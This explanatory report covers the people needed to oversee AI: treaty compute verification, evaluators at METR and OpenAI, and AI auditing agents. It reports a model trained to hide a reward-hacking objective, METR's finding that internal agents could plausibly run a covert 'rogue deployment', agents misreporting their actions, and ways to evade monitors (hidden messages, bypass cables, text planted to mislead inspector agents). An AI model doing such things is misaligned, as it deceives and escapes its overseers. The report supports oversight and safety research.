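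*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, argues that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace technical methods that don't exist yet. If so, an agreement signed soon would need more inspectors than one signed after engineers had developed those methods.

Interviewers would ask staff how their data centre has been used and look for contradictions in the answers. They would need to understand technical answers and preferably speak the staff's language. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the verification methods most ready for use because neither needs new technology. But a government that plans to cheat can tell only a few loyal people and keep them away from interviewers, so Harack and colleagues would not rely on such methods alone to verify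 an agreement.

They also describe a separate role, the assessor, who examines secret code or data and decides whether it complies. An assessor might spot a problem that an automated test was not designed to find. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments inspect source code in tightly controlled rooms.

Assessors will remember what they saw after an assessment ends, whereas technicians can wipe a computer's memory. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that assessors might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or major AI company. In an extreme case, assessors might live and work at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most circumstances. Even the ban could put off machine-learning engineers who expect to return to the industry.

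### The people building the tools

Verification could need far fewer researchers than inspection staff, because a few teams can design equipment for every data centre in the world, while guards and technicians have to work at each one. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Published estimates of how long the work would take vary with the method.

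| Task | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start interviews and whistleblower programmes | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Build a demonstration tap | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Design and deploy devices outside the chip | Perhaps only several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Prepare full-scale verification | At least a year, perhaps a few | Harack and colleagues |
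| Put new chip functions into widespread use | Several years | Harack and colleagues |

Cankaya says that deployment should take weeks or months, as a design requirement rather than a forecast. The shorter estimates in the table are also optimistic for a working system because, unlike a demonstration tap, it needs 40 trained crews and a treaty that lets them into the building.

Cankaya writes that a lack of shared vision and "human capital" holds the field back. He has also blamed shortages of talent, funding and coordination while asking engineers, diplomats and funders to contact him. He has a reason to stress the talent shortage because he is recruiting, but people who try to hire specialists also learn how hard they are to find.

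The people Cankaya wants include data-centre network engineers, cryptographers, specialists in light-based communication, and engineers who work with FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. He wants them for work such as building an active warden, a device that rewrites network traffic to remove hidden messages, directly into the circuits of an FPGA. He says nobody has done this yet.

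Nobody seems to have counted the researchers in this field. The Harack, Baker and Cankaya reports have 36 different authors in total. Many of the Harack report's 27 contributors specialise in policy and would not build a device. About 40 people attended a Berkeley workshop on AI verification initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. These figures overlap and exclude any secret government work, but they suggest a public field of dozens of people, or perhaps a few hundred.

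The workshop's participants found almost nobody in China working on AI verification for treaties. This shortage could matter a great deal for an agreement between the United States and China, since each government would want its own experts to examine verification equipment before letting it into a data centre.

Some teams have moved on to testing hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the engineering firm is building, which uses network taps to check AI work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on servers with H100 chips. A government-funded red team, whose specialists try to defeat the methods, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo builds this kind of equipment, so its confidence in the field is less persuasive than the red team's findings will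 be.

### Guarding 40 data centres

Taps and sensors are of little use if somebody can run an extra cable past them. Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards or monitoring equipment will protect the site. Protecting sites could employ more people than all the research.

A week has 168 hours. Suppose a guard who works full time is on duty for an average of 32 hours a week over the year, after holidays, illness and training. One post that needs somebody present at all times then takes 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 people. Two posts at each of 40 data centres would take:

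2 × 40 × 5.25 = 420 people

Two posts might mean one person at the entrance and another watching the equipment. More people could easily be needed. Cankaya suggests that data-centre owners may insist on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another, in case the other side has bribed or threatened one of them. If each post needed two people at once, the total would be 840.

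Remote sensors could replace many of these guards. Cameras can show who touches a server, and other instruments can detect unexpected radio signals or sounds. The next table gives invented but plausible staffing for 40 sites with no resident guards.

| Remote work | Assumption | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---:|
| Control room | Four desks, day and night | 21 |
| False alarms | One per site each week, four hours each | 5 |
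| Repairs and calibration | One technician for four sites | 10 |
| Inspection visits | Six one-week visits to each site by four people | 23 |
| **Total** | | **59** |

The total is about a seventh of the 420 guards. Keeping one resident post at each site would add 210 people, bringing the total to 269.

The 59 workers would need more technical skill than guards do. Technicians must be able to tell sensor wear from tampering, security specialists must protect the connection between the site and the control room, and analysts must interpret alarms. Cankaya points out that a mismatched hash might come from an attempt to cheat, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory. Inspectors who dismiss every fault can miss real cheating, but the agreement may collapse if they treat every fault as cheating.

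The data centre's owner may also object to live cameras. Cankaya proposes that the sensors looking for hidden signals send the verifier only an alarm. Staff in the control room would then see less, and inspectors would probably have to visit more often.

### What nuclear inspectors show about staffing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a system called safeguards to check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. In recent years it has had roughly 280 inspectors for more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. They make about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year.

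This is about one inspector for every five locations. The 420 guards in the example are more than ten for each data centre, roughly 50 times as many per site. The IAEA needs so few inspectors because it rarely has to station one permanently at a site. Inspectors check the operator's accounts, weigh or measure the material, and use cameras and seals to see whether anyone has moved it since their last visit.

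Chips are harder than uranium to monitor with seals and visits. A seal on a container can show that the uranium inside hasn't moved, but a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work in seconds without leaving its rack. Inspectors would have to rely on taps and other records to learn what the chips did between visits. If this monitoring worked well, a compute inspectorate could resemble the IAEA, but otherwise it would need far more people at each site.

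New IAEA inspectors take an introductory course of about three months and then learn on the job from experienced colleagues. Many already have a background in nuclear science or engineering, so the course doesn't have to teach them the whole subject. A similar course could teach a data-centre engineer how to inspect, but three months would be too short to make a hardware-security specialist of someone without a technical background.

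The IAEA normally limits professional staff to seven years, though it makes exceptions. The limit brings in people from more countries and keeps their knowledge current, but it removes experienced inspectors. If each member of a 420-person compute inspectorate stayed exactly seven years, the inspectorate would have to recruit 60 replacements a year. With three months of training each, 15 people would be in training at any time.

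Under the standard safeguards agreement, a country can reject inspectors the IAEA proposes and can later object to those it had accepted. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors. The IAEA's director general said this removed about a third of the agency's core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran.

Governments would probably refuse some of a compute inspectorate's candidates too, especially people who had worked for a rival's intelligence service or AI companies. If they rejected one in three, the inspectorate would need 630 qualified candidates to fill 420 posts. Governments might also reject the best hardware-security specialists most often, fearing that they could steal secrets.

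Harack and colleagues think data centres should be easier to open to inspectors than missile bases were. A visitor can see the layout, equipment and cables, but can't read a secret model by looking at the server. They note that American and Soviet inspectors visited far more sensitive sites under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after long negotiations over what they could see. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI chips away from military equipment, so that an inspection reveals nothing else.

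### Officers who trace exported chips

Some officials already check where AI chips are. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and the Commerce Department stations export control officers abroad to visit foreign buyers. An officer may visit before the government approves a sale to check that the buyer is genuine, or afterwards to check that the goods are where the buyer said they would be.

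There were only about a dozen of these officers in 2023, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. With colleagues who travelled from the United States, they completed about 1,500 checks that year. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so only some concerned chips.

An officer can count servers and read serial numbers without being an AI specialist. It is harder to recognise a shell company, trace a chain of resales and persuade a reluctant buyer to allow an inspection. The officer also needs the host government's permission. In October 2022 the United States announced that it would restrict trade with companies whose governments had prevented it from checking them.

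Even if an officer finds the servers in place, the buyer can resell them as soon as the officer leaves. Chips that report their own location could help officers detect such resales and decide which buyers to visit. Engineers would have to make the location signal hard to fake, and someone would still have to follow up when a chip stopped reporting.

The officers' work directly affects whether a treaty inspectorate could trust its count of chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips would fill a sizeable data centre, and inspectors who visited only declared sites would never see it.

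### How much good hardware would leave for inspectors to do

Cankaya argues that designers should eliminate manual inspection wherever they can. Inspectors might learn secrets, and no human staff could review the millions of pieces of AI work he expects a large system to screen each day. He would have AI "inspector agents" do much of the reviewing. Hausenloy and Li have built an early version that reads measurements such as power use and temperature and estimates whether chips are training a model or running one. People would need to test such agents, because an operator could plant text in the evidence to mislead them.

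Cryptography could reduce the work further. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a medium-sized language model over 2,048 tokens. A 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one piece of work in 1,000 requires 3,000 random checks. At 803 seconds each, these would take about four weeks on one chip, or one day on 28 chips.

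The experiment suggests that this approach would take little enough computation to use for random checks, but the proof has to reproduce the original chip's tiny rounding errors, which researchers haven't yet managed. If they do, verifiers might no longer need the secure computers or the three teams that would build them.

Better proofs would mainly reduce the number of people needed to review evidence. A proof can show that a recorded calculation was correct, but it can't show that the building has no unrecorded cable. Cankaya expects physical monitoring with cameras, sensors and possibly vetted guards to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. In the example of 40 sites, most of the 59 remote staff would therefore still be needed. Better proofs also wouldn't help find undeclared data centres, which would remain a job for intelligence analysts and export control officers.

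## Which skills carry over between the three fields

Computer security specialists can find work in all three fields, while experts on altered chips are useful mainly in compute verification. The more easily people can move between the fields, the fewer people governments need to train from scratch.

### The three jobs compared

Of the three fields, compute verification draws on the most unusual mix of trades. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal for recruits, even asks for people who build hardware for high-frequency trading, where firms compete to process market data a fraction of a second sooner. *AI hardware*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, encourages people who already know AI chips to move into AI governance.

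Each entry in the table begins with its source or with the word "Inference".

| | AI auditing | Incident attribution | Compute verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Core knowledge** | Brundage and colleagues: AI evaluation, safety, security and governance | METR's job advertisement: security investigations, and how developers train and deploy models | *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*: data-centre networks, cryptography, hardware security, machine-learning systems |
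| **Evidence handled** | Brundage and colleagues: model outputs, risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs, interviews | Wijk and colleagues: agents' transcripts and messages, interviews | Baker and colleagues: chip records, network traffic, power readings, interviews, whistleblowers' reports |
| **Access or clearance** | Brundage and colleagues: confidential company material, some of it only on site | Inference: logs and models from several companies, with clearance if a state may be involved | Inference: entry to data centres, with the host government's approval |
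| **Likely previous job** | Brundage and colleagues: AI testing, security testing, accounting, law or academic research | METR's job advertisement: security incident response | 80,000 Hours: work on AI hardware |
| **Time to become useful** | Inference: weeks to run a standard test, a year or more to lead an audit | Inference: weeks to trace an agent's actions, years to explain a model's behaviour | Inference: about three months to inspect a site, years to judge chip security |
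| **Typical mistake of a newcomer** | Inference: testing a model carefully without checking that the company released the same version | Inference: believing the agent's own account of what it did | Inference: taking every faulty reading for cheating, or none |

The last two rows are the least certain, because employers have published little about how newcomers perform. The three-month figure for a site inspector comes from the introductory course for nuclear inspectors.

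### The common core

People in all three jobs need to know enough security engineering to work out how somebody could have cheated. An auditor checks whether an employee could switch off a model's safeguards, an incident investigator checks whether an intruder edited the logs, and a compute verifier looks for cables that bypass the network tap.

Specialists in all three fields also handle evidence in much the same way. They keep an unaltered copy, record who has had access to it and try to find out what is missing. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not tell at first that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. An auditor who receives selected minutes, or a verifier who receives incomplete delivery records, can also fail to notice the gaps.

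Statistical judgement transfers especially well. The formula for random chip inspections also applies to model tests. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 300 randomly chosen trials, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that its rate of dangerous answers in such trials is below 1 per cent. The auditor can't conclude that the model would never give a dangerous answer, or that it would behave the same way in situations unlike the trials.

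All three jobs end in a report that other people use to make decisions. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state what the auditors examined, what they left out and why, how much assurance they can give, and any reservations. Readers of an incident report or an inspection report need the same information.

The deeper technical skills transfer poorly. A researcher who can draw out a model's hidden abilities has learned how models respond to instructions and training, which doesn't help her recognise a circuit that somebody altered at the factory. A chip designer might spot the altered circuit but not know how to design an experiment that distinguishes a model's mistake from deliberate deception. Each would need years to learn the other's work.

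### Four possible recruits

Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) write in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that an AI auditor has to know audit theory, the client's industry, general computing, AI technology, ethics and law, among other things. They conclude that one person is unlikely to know all of this and that teams will do the work. Their group included staff of the accounting firm Deloitte, which could sell such audits, but the length of the list supports their conclusion.

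Employers can therefore best assess a recruit by asking which part of a team's work she could do. Nobody seems to have tested people from different professions on the same tasks, so the answers below are inferences from what the jobs involve.

**A financial auditor** could start with a developer's governance records, checking whether the release committee met, whether the right people approved each model and whether the dates agree. Some of this work is already familiar to financial auditors. Ema and colleagues point out that when a Japanese company uses an AI system to prepare its accounts, its financial auditor has to check the important controls around that system. An auditor could also compare a data centre's purchase records with its declared chips, much as she would check a warehouse's stock.

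Senior financial auditors could lead AI audits after training in how developers build and test models. Their current work is close to the role that Brundage and colleagues want for a lead auditor, who would coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. Financial auditors would still depend on others to judge whether a test for biological weapons knowledge was any good, and they could not explain why a model misbehaved.

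**Cyber incident responders** are the natural first recruits for an AI incident. On their first day, they could secure the logs, trace a login and put events in order, and in an audit they could test the developer's defences. With some months of training, they could read agents' transcripts critically, replay an incident under a researcher's direction, or respond to alarms from data-centre sensors. They still couldn't search training data for the origin of a behaviour or examine a chip for hidden functions.

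**Machine-learning engineers** have the most to offer across the three fields. They could run benchmarks for an auditor, recreate the conditions of an incident for an investigator, and rerun a data centre's declared workloads for a verifier. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that suits them, since it can include a coding test, practical exercises and a work trial of about two days.

An engineer may never have handled evidence that somebody else will dispute. Her instinct after a failure is to fix the fault and restart the system, which can destroy what an investigator needs. She would have to learn to preserve evidence, interview staff and design tests that are hard for a model to detect. Other people would still have to do the work that requires expertise in biology, law and chip security.

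Nuclear inspectors know how to check a government's declaration against what is in the building. They could plan random visits, apply seals, negotiate access to rooms and report discrepancies without accusing anyone too early. People from their field have taken an interest, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies is among the institutions represented in the report by Harack and colleagues.

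A nuclear inspector moving into compute verification would need training to recognise server equipment and interpret network and power records. The inspector would also have to stop relying on seals, which are much less useful for chips than for uranium. An inspector could help an AI audit team organise interviews and inspections, but could not test a model or find the cause of its behaviour.

Accountants, incident responders, inspectors and machine-learning engineers could each do useful work immediately in at least one of the three fields, but none could do every part of the job in any of them. The first three groups can take over a lot of the machine-learning engineers' work, but they can't replace them.

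### Dividing a job into tasks

Cybersecurity employers faced a similar problem, so the US government developed a common vocabulary, the NICE framework. *Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)* (Petersen, Santos et al., 2020) describes work as tasks, links each task to the knowledge and skills it requires, and groups related tasks into work roles. For example, troubleshooting hardware and software is a task, and recognising an alert from an intrusion detector is a skill.

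NIST's *Occupations, Jobs, and Work Roles* explains that one job may cover several work roles or only part of one, and that a team can share a role. An employer can therefore give a few of a scarce expert's tasks to somebody else.

NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) lists 962 tasks, 693 items of knowledge and 556 skills. Many of these apply to more than one role. For example, *Collect intrusion artifacts*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, assigns that task to incident response, digital forensics and digital evidence analysis.

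Even neighbouring roles differ more than their names suggest. *NICE Framework v2.2.0 Protection & Defense (PD) Category*, an unsigned reference document based on NIST's lists, gives 106 statements of tasks, knowledge and skills for incident response and 181 for digital forensics. The two roles share 48 of these, so a forensics specialist meets 45 per cent of the incident response list, while an incident responder meets only 27 per cent of the forensics list.

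These percentages are rough guides at best, because they give knowledge of password policies the same weight as knowledge of how to take hardware apart and work out its design. The lists also describe similar work in different words. For example, responders "perform forensically sound image collection", while forensics specialists "create forensically sound duplicates of evidence". The true overlap is therefore probably larger than 48, but a responder who moved into forensics would still have a lot to learn.

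The same method could help an AI incident team. The table divides up a hypothetical investigation that takes five people 13 weeks, or 65 person-weeks.

| Task | Person-weeks | Who could do it |
|---|---:|---|
| Preserve and index the evidence | 10 | Digital forensics specialist |
| Build a timeline from the logs | 12 | Incident responder |
| Read a sample of transcripts | 18 | Trained analyst |
| Run experiments on the model | 12 | Machine-learning researcher |
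| Search the training data | 8 | Machine-learning researcher |
| Write the report | 5 | Lead investigator |

Two machine-learning researchers with 44 productive weeks each have 88 weeks a year between them. If they did everything themselves, they could finish one investigation and about a third of another. If they did only the experiments and the training data search, each investigation would take 20 weeks of their combined time, or perhaps 24 with time to brief their colleagues and check their work, so they could serve three investigations a year. Other people would still have to do the remaining 45 weeks of work on each investigation, so dividing the work this way uses less of the scarce expertise but doesn't reduce the total labour.

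Splitting the work also carries the risk that an analyst who reads transcripts without understanding the experiments may discard the passage that explains them. Splitting works best for routine tasks, and a new kind of incident may involve few of them. Petersen and colleagues suggest that an employer that can't list the tasks in advance should choose people for the broad abilities the problem is likely to require. An incident team probably needs both fixed tasks for preserving evidence and a less rigidly divided group to look for the cause.

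NIST has not yet defined the roles that AI oversight would need. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* sets out NIST's plans to cover attacks on AI systems, the use of AI in security work and the effects of AI on an organisation's staff and strategy. These are different from explaining a model's behaviour. But Petersen and colleagues invite other fields to reuse their method, so an AI audit body could write its own task list without waiting for NIST.

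### Where METR's recruits came from

An organisation that hires evaluators may bring new people into AI safety or take people away from other useful work. People have argued publicly about this in the case of METR's recruits.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said only two or three of its employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. A critic recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. He named 14, including former research fellows, grantmakers and doctoral students, and thought they would probably be working on something related if METR did not exist.

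Barnes conceded that her first wording had been too strong, but she disputed many of the examples. METR had hired one of the people cited straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate, and several had worked in grantmaking or policy. She and the critic disagreed largely because she counted previous full-time technical jobs, while the critic counted years of involvement.

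Barnes also named about 30 people at Anthropic who had spent years in technical safety work elsewhere. Another participant agreed with her that METR had done little harm to the supply of technical researchers, but thought Anthropic had done a great deal of harm. The critic's side replied that good generalists and communicators also mattered and might be scarcer. The participants relied largely on memory, and none of them could know what each recruit would otherwise have done. Even so, the exchange makes it likely that METR drew heavily on people already interested in AI safety but took far fewer established technical researchers than Anthropic did.

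Such hiring can add more people to evaluation than it adds to AI safety as a whole. Suppose an evaluation organization hires three people from other evaluation organizations, four from AI safety research and three from ordinary software companies. Seven more people now work in evaluation, but only three more work in AI safety, because safety research has lost four. A recruiter who wants to enlarge both workforces should look mainly at people like the responder and the financial auditor, whose present employers do no AI safety work.

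### Counting the same person twice

If a government asked each of the three fields how many specialists it had and added the answers, it would count some people more than once. Suppose 60 people could audit a developer, 30 could investigate an incident and 40 could verify compute. The lists add up to 130. But suppose 15 people are on both the audit and incident lists, ten on both the audit and compute lists, and five on both the incident and compute lists, and that three of these people are on all three. The number of different people is:

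130 − (15 + 10 + 5) + 3 = 103

The three people on every list come off three times with the overlaps, so the formula adds them back once.

Some people who write about oversight already work across these fields. Ben Harack, Robert Trager and Ben Bucknall contributed to both the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues and the compute verification report by Harack and colleagues. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim (2025) put the number of people in technical AI governance in the hundreds. That field includes work on verification, so adding his figure to an estimate of evaluators or compute researchers would probably count many people twice.

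Estimates of how many specialists are needed can also double-count. Brundage and colleagues propose that the deepest audits include checks on how a company used its compute, and that serious incidents trigger new reviews. If one estimate covers these audits and others cover compute verification and incident investigation, adding them together counts some of the work twice.

A person who can work in two of these fields is still more useful than someone who can work in only one. For example, she can work on audits in a quiet month and join an investigation when something goes wrong. But a serious incident calls for both an investigation and a new audit, so both employers are likely to need her in the same week.

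With perhaps six of its 25 technical staff inside Anthropic, METR would have 19 left for everything else. An incident investigation that needed five of them for 13 weeks would take about a quarter of that group away from audits and research. Two such investigations at once would take more than half. A government that relies on a group like this for both audits and incident investigations should avoid counting the same staff time toward both, and should decide before an incident which audits can wait.

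## Whether people are the limiting factor

If a group as small as METR can't staff an audit and an investigation at the same time, training more specialists looks like the obvious remedy. The case for it has four premises:

1. The checking that governments and the public need exceeds what the present staff can do.
2. More money would not soon bring in enough competent people.
3. Better access to developers' systems would not close the gap.
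4. Software cannot replace the missing staff.

All four could be true even if something other than a shortage of people limits the checking. Suppose a country needs 50 assessments a year, its evaluators have time for 20, and developers agree to only eight. The country has too few evaluators, because 30 assessments would remain undone even if developers agreed to all 50. But hiring ten more evaluators this year would not increase the number of assessments, because developers would still agree to only eight.

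### The work that evaluators already do

Between March and early November 2026, METR published eight reviews or tests that each covered one developer's models, risk reports or monitoring systems. Six were of Anthropic and two were of OpenAI. Some were small jobs. METR assigned one person for three weeks to test Anthropic's monitoring, for example. In the same period, METR's staff took part in the Hugging Face inquiry and examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report.

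Testing models also takes more work than it used to. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations prompted models as a chatbot user would. To test an agent that can run programs for hours, evaluators need to give it a realistic computer system to work in and then study long records of what it did.

Even so, the claim that evaluators can't do all the necessary checking depends on who decides what is necessary, and evaluators have an interest in a high estimate of how much is needed. OpenAI found an assessor for each of the four projects it announced in November 2026, so a developer that wants a limited assessment can evidently get one.

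Developers' own promises are a less arbitrary standard. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Even six resident evaluators at each of six frontier developers would mean 36 people, more than METR's entire technical staff. Apollo Research, Transluce and Faculty could supply some of them, but all three have other work. There are probably too few people for permanent teams at every developer, but enough for the short, narrow assessments that developers have accepted so far.

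### METR's money and its vacancies

METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite raising substantial funding. According to Business Standard's account of the interview, she said the problem was talent, not money. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). If each employee cost $600,000 a year in pay, benefits and computing, $71 million would support 35 people for more than three years. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, though two months is a short time to hire researchers.

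Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money". He asked who would pay evaluators and said they needed a viable business model. He and Barnes can both be right, because donors can give one nonprofit more money than it can quickly spend without giving an accounting firm any reason to train AI auditors. An engineer thinking of changing careers may also want to know whether anyone will pay for audits in five years.

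Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, has had less trouble expanding. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its benchmarks measure how well models do the work of particular industries, and many software engineers could probably learn to build them. Money can evidently bring people into this kind of evaluation work within a year. Investigating whether a model is deceiving its developer takes rarer skills, so METR's difficulty is better evidence about the supply of people for that work.

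Vacancies are ambiguous evidence of a shortage. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advertisement for a research post in Berkeley, offered between $285,548 and $503,116. A job site listed it in March and still listed it in June. But employers often leave a general advertisement open while they hire several people through it, so the listing does not prove that METR failed to find anyone.

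The offer may also be below the going rate. METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", but developers can also offer shares, which METR cannot do as a nonprofit. If a researcher turns down $503,000 because a developer offers twice as much in total, her refusal is evidence that METR would have to pay more, not that there is a market shortage as Barnow and colleagues define it.

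METR's hiring standard matters at least as much as its pay. METR's job listing *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offers $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional candidates. The recruit has to judge researchers' work on a range of problems, catch mistakes early, and know when to insist on rigour and when to finish quickly. Few people can do all of that, and many audit tasks don't require it.

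Suppose 500 people apply for such posts, METR considers ten of them good enough, and six accept. If a lower standard let 30 through and the same proportion accepted, METR would hire 18. The shortage would shrink by 12 people with no change in pay or the number of applicants.

METR may have good reasons for its standard, since a weak evaluator can give a dangerous model a clean report, and experienced staff lose time correcting weak work. METR also tries not to take people from other useful safety work, which rules out some of the strongest candidates. Its vacancies are therefore evidence of a shortage of exceptional researchers whom METR is willing to recruit, which is much narrower than a shortage of people who could help with audits. Barnes also has a practical reason to discuss the shortage publicly, since an interview about it may attract applicants.

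Knowing why candidates turn METR down would help show whether people are the limiting factor. If most of them go to developers for higher pay, better salaries could attract them. If hardly anyone meets METR's standard at any salary, it will have to train people or divide its jobs into parts that more people can do.

### OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as protection against the company's blind spots. How much they protect it depends on what OpenAI lets the assessors see and publish.

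METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API in June 2026. METR could also read the model's raw written reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about its safety claims. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published.

The four agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November 2026, go further. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and saved versions of models. What each assessor can do varies considerably.

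| Assessor | Access | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and staff | OpenAI can withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| METR | Saved models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | A handful of models and selected safety tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
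| Goodfire | Internal models and systems, to study training runs | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's team may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo Research can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's terms, quoted by thezvi, allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

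Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A complete copy of its findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She wants evaluators to interview employees because "they tell you what you're missing".

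OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says auditors need the access an employee has and cannot do their job if OpenAI hires them for one specific task. He calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and thinks the company now wants to abandon it quietly.

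Balesni says that during his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more. He also says former colleagues are afraid to speak to outsiders. Both men are in dispute with their former employer, but the published terms support their main complaint, because those terms impose restrictions that no employee studying safety has to work under.

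In reply, OpenAI said that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list and can request statements from the company about things they learn informally. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason for caution, since thieves target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its computer systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Such risks can justify secure laptops and background checks, but they don't explain why an assessor who is already on site should need permission to talk to an employee there.

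### What evaluators could do with better access

An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of how much access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training. They then gave four teams of researchers three days to find the aim. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model only through an API, failed.

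Only one team had restricted access, so the experiment can't separate the effect of access from the effect of the team. Access probably helped, though, because researchers with the training data could search it for the cause. The API team could only guess which questions might get a revealing answer from the model, and adding people to it would have produced more guesses.

Better access has also let existing staff do more. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its Frontier Risk Report drew on studying the most capable internal models at four developers and information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR did this work with a few dozen staff, and even a much larger team could not have run the same tests without access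 to the internal models.

On the other hand, better access creates work. Suppose OpenAI's staff wrote 50,000 Slack messages a day, and OpenAI let Apollo Research's team of six read them. At ten seconds per message, the team would need about 139 hours to read one day's messages, or about 23 hours per person. The evaluators would have to search the messages instead, and somebody who understands OpenAI's projects would have to choose the search terms. The Hugging Face investigators had the same problem with transcripts.

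Evaluators with full access would therefore be short of time, but this does not show that a shortage of evaluators limits checking now. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour at OpenAI, but OpenAI agreed only to a study of one training run. Hiring another METR researcher would not have widened that agreement. Compute verification is an extreme case, because inspectors cannot enter a rival state's data centres without a treaty, however many of them there are.

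Access can also change much faster than the supply of skilled staff. OpenAI could let evaluators read its internal messages next week, but a researcher may need years to become a good judge of a model's behaviour. If governments don't start training people until developers grant more access, the shortage of staff could then become the main obstacle.

### AI systems as auditors

Researchers have tested AI agents as auditors by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the agents find it. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), by Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, describes three kinds of agent.

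An investigator agent was given the model with the secret aim that human teams had examined in the contest. It could question the model, search the training data and examine the model's inner workings, and it found the aim in 13 per cent of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. A different agent wrote tests for particular behaviours, and 88 per cent of its tests distinguished a faulty model from a normal one. The last agent held many short conversations with a model to look for anything odd, and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

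A success rate of 13 per cent sounds more useful if agents can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one right answer in ten would be:

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75 per cent

But those ten attempts would on average contain about nine wrong answers, and somebody would have to recognise the right one. The researchers in the contest already knew the answer, but an auditor of a new model would not, so she would have to test each plausible explanation.

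Software does much better at producing and scoring large numbers of tests. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates this work. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. One model plays the user and simulates the software around the target model, and another reads the conversation and scores the target's behaviour. Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 such situations. A person can write a description in minutes, whereas building the same test by hand might take days.

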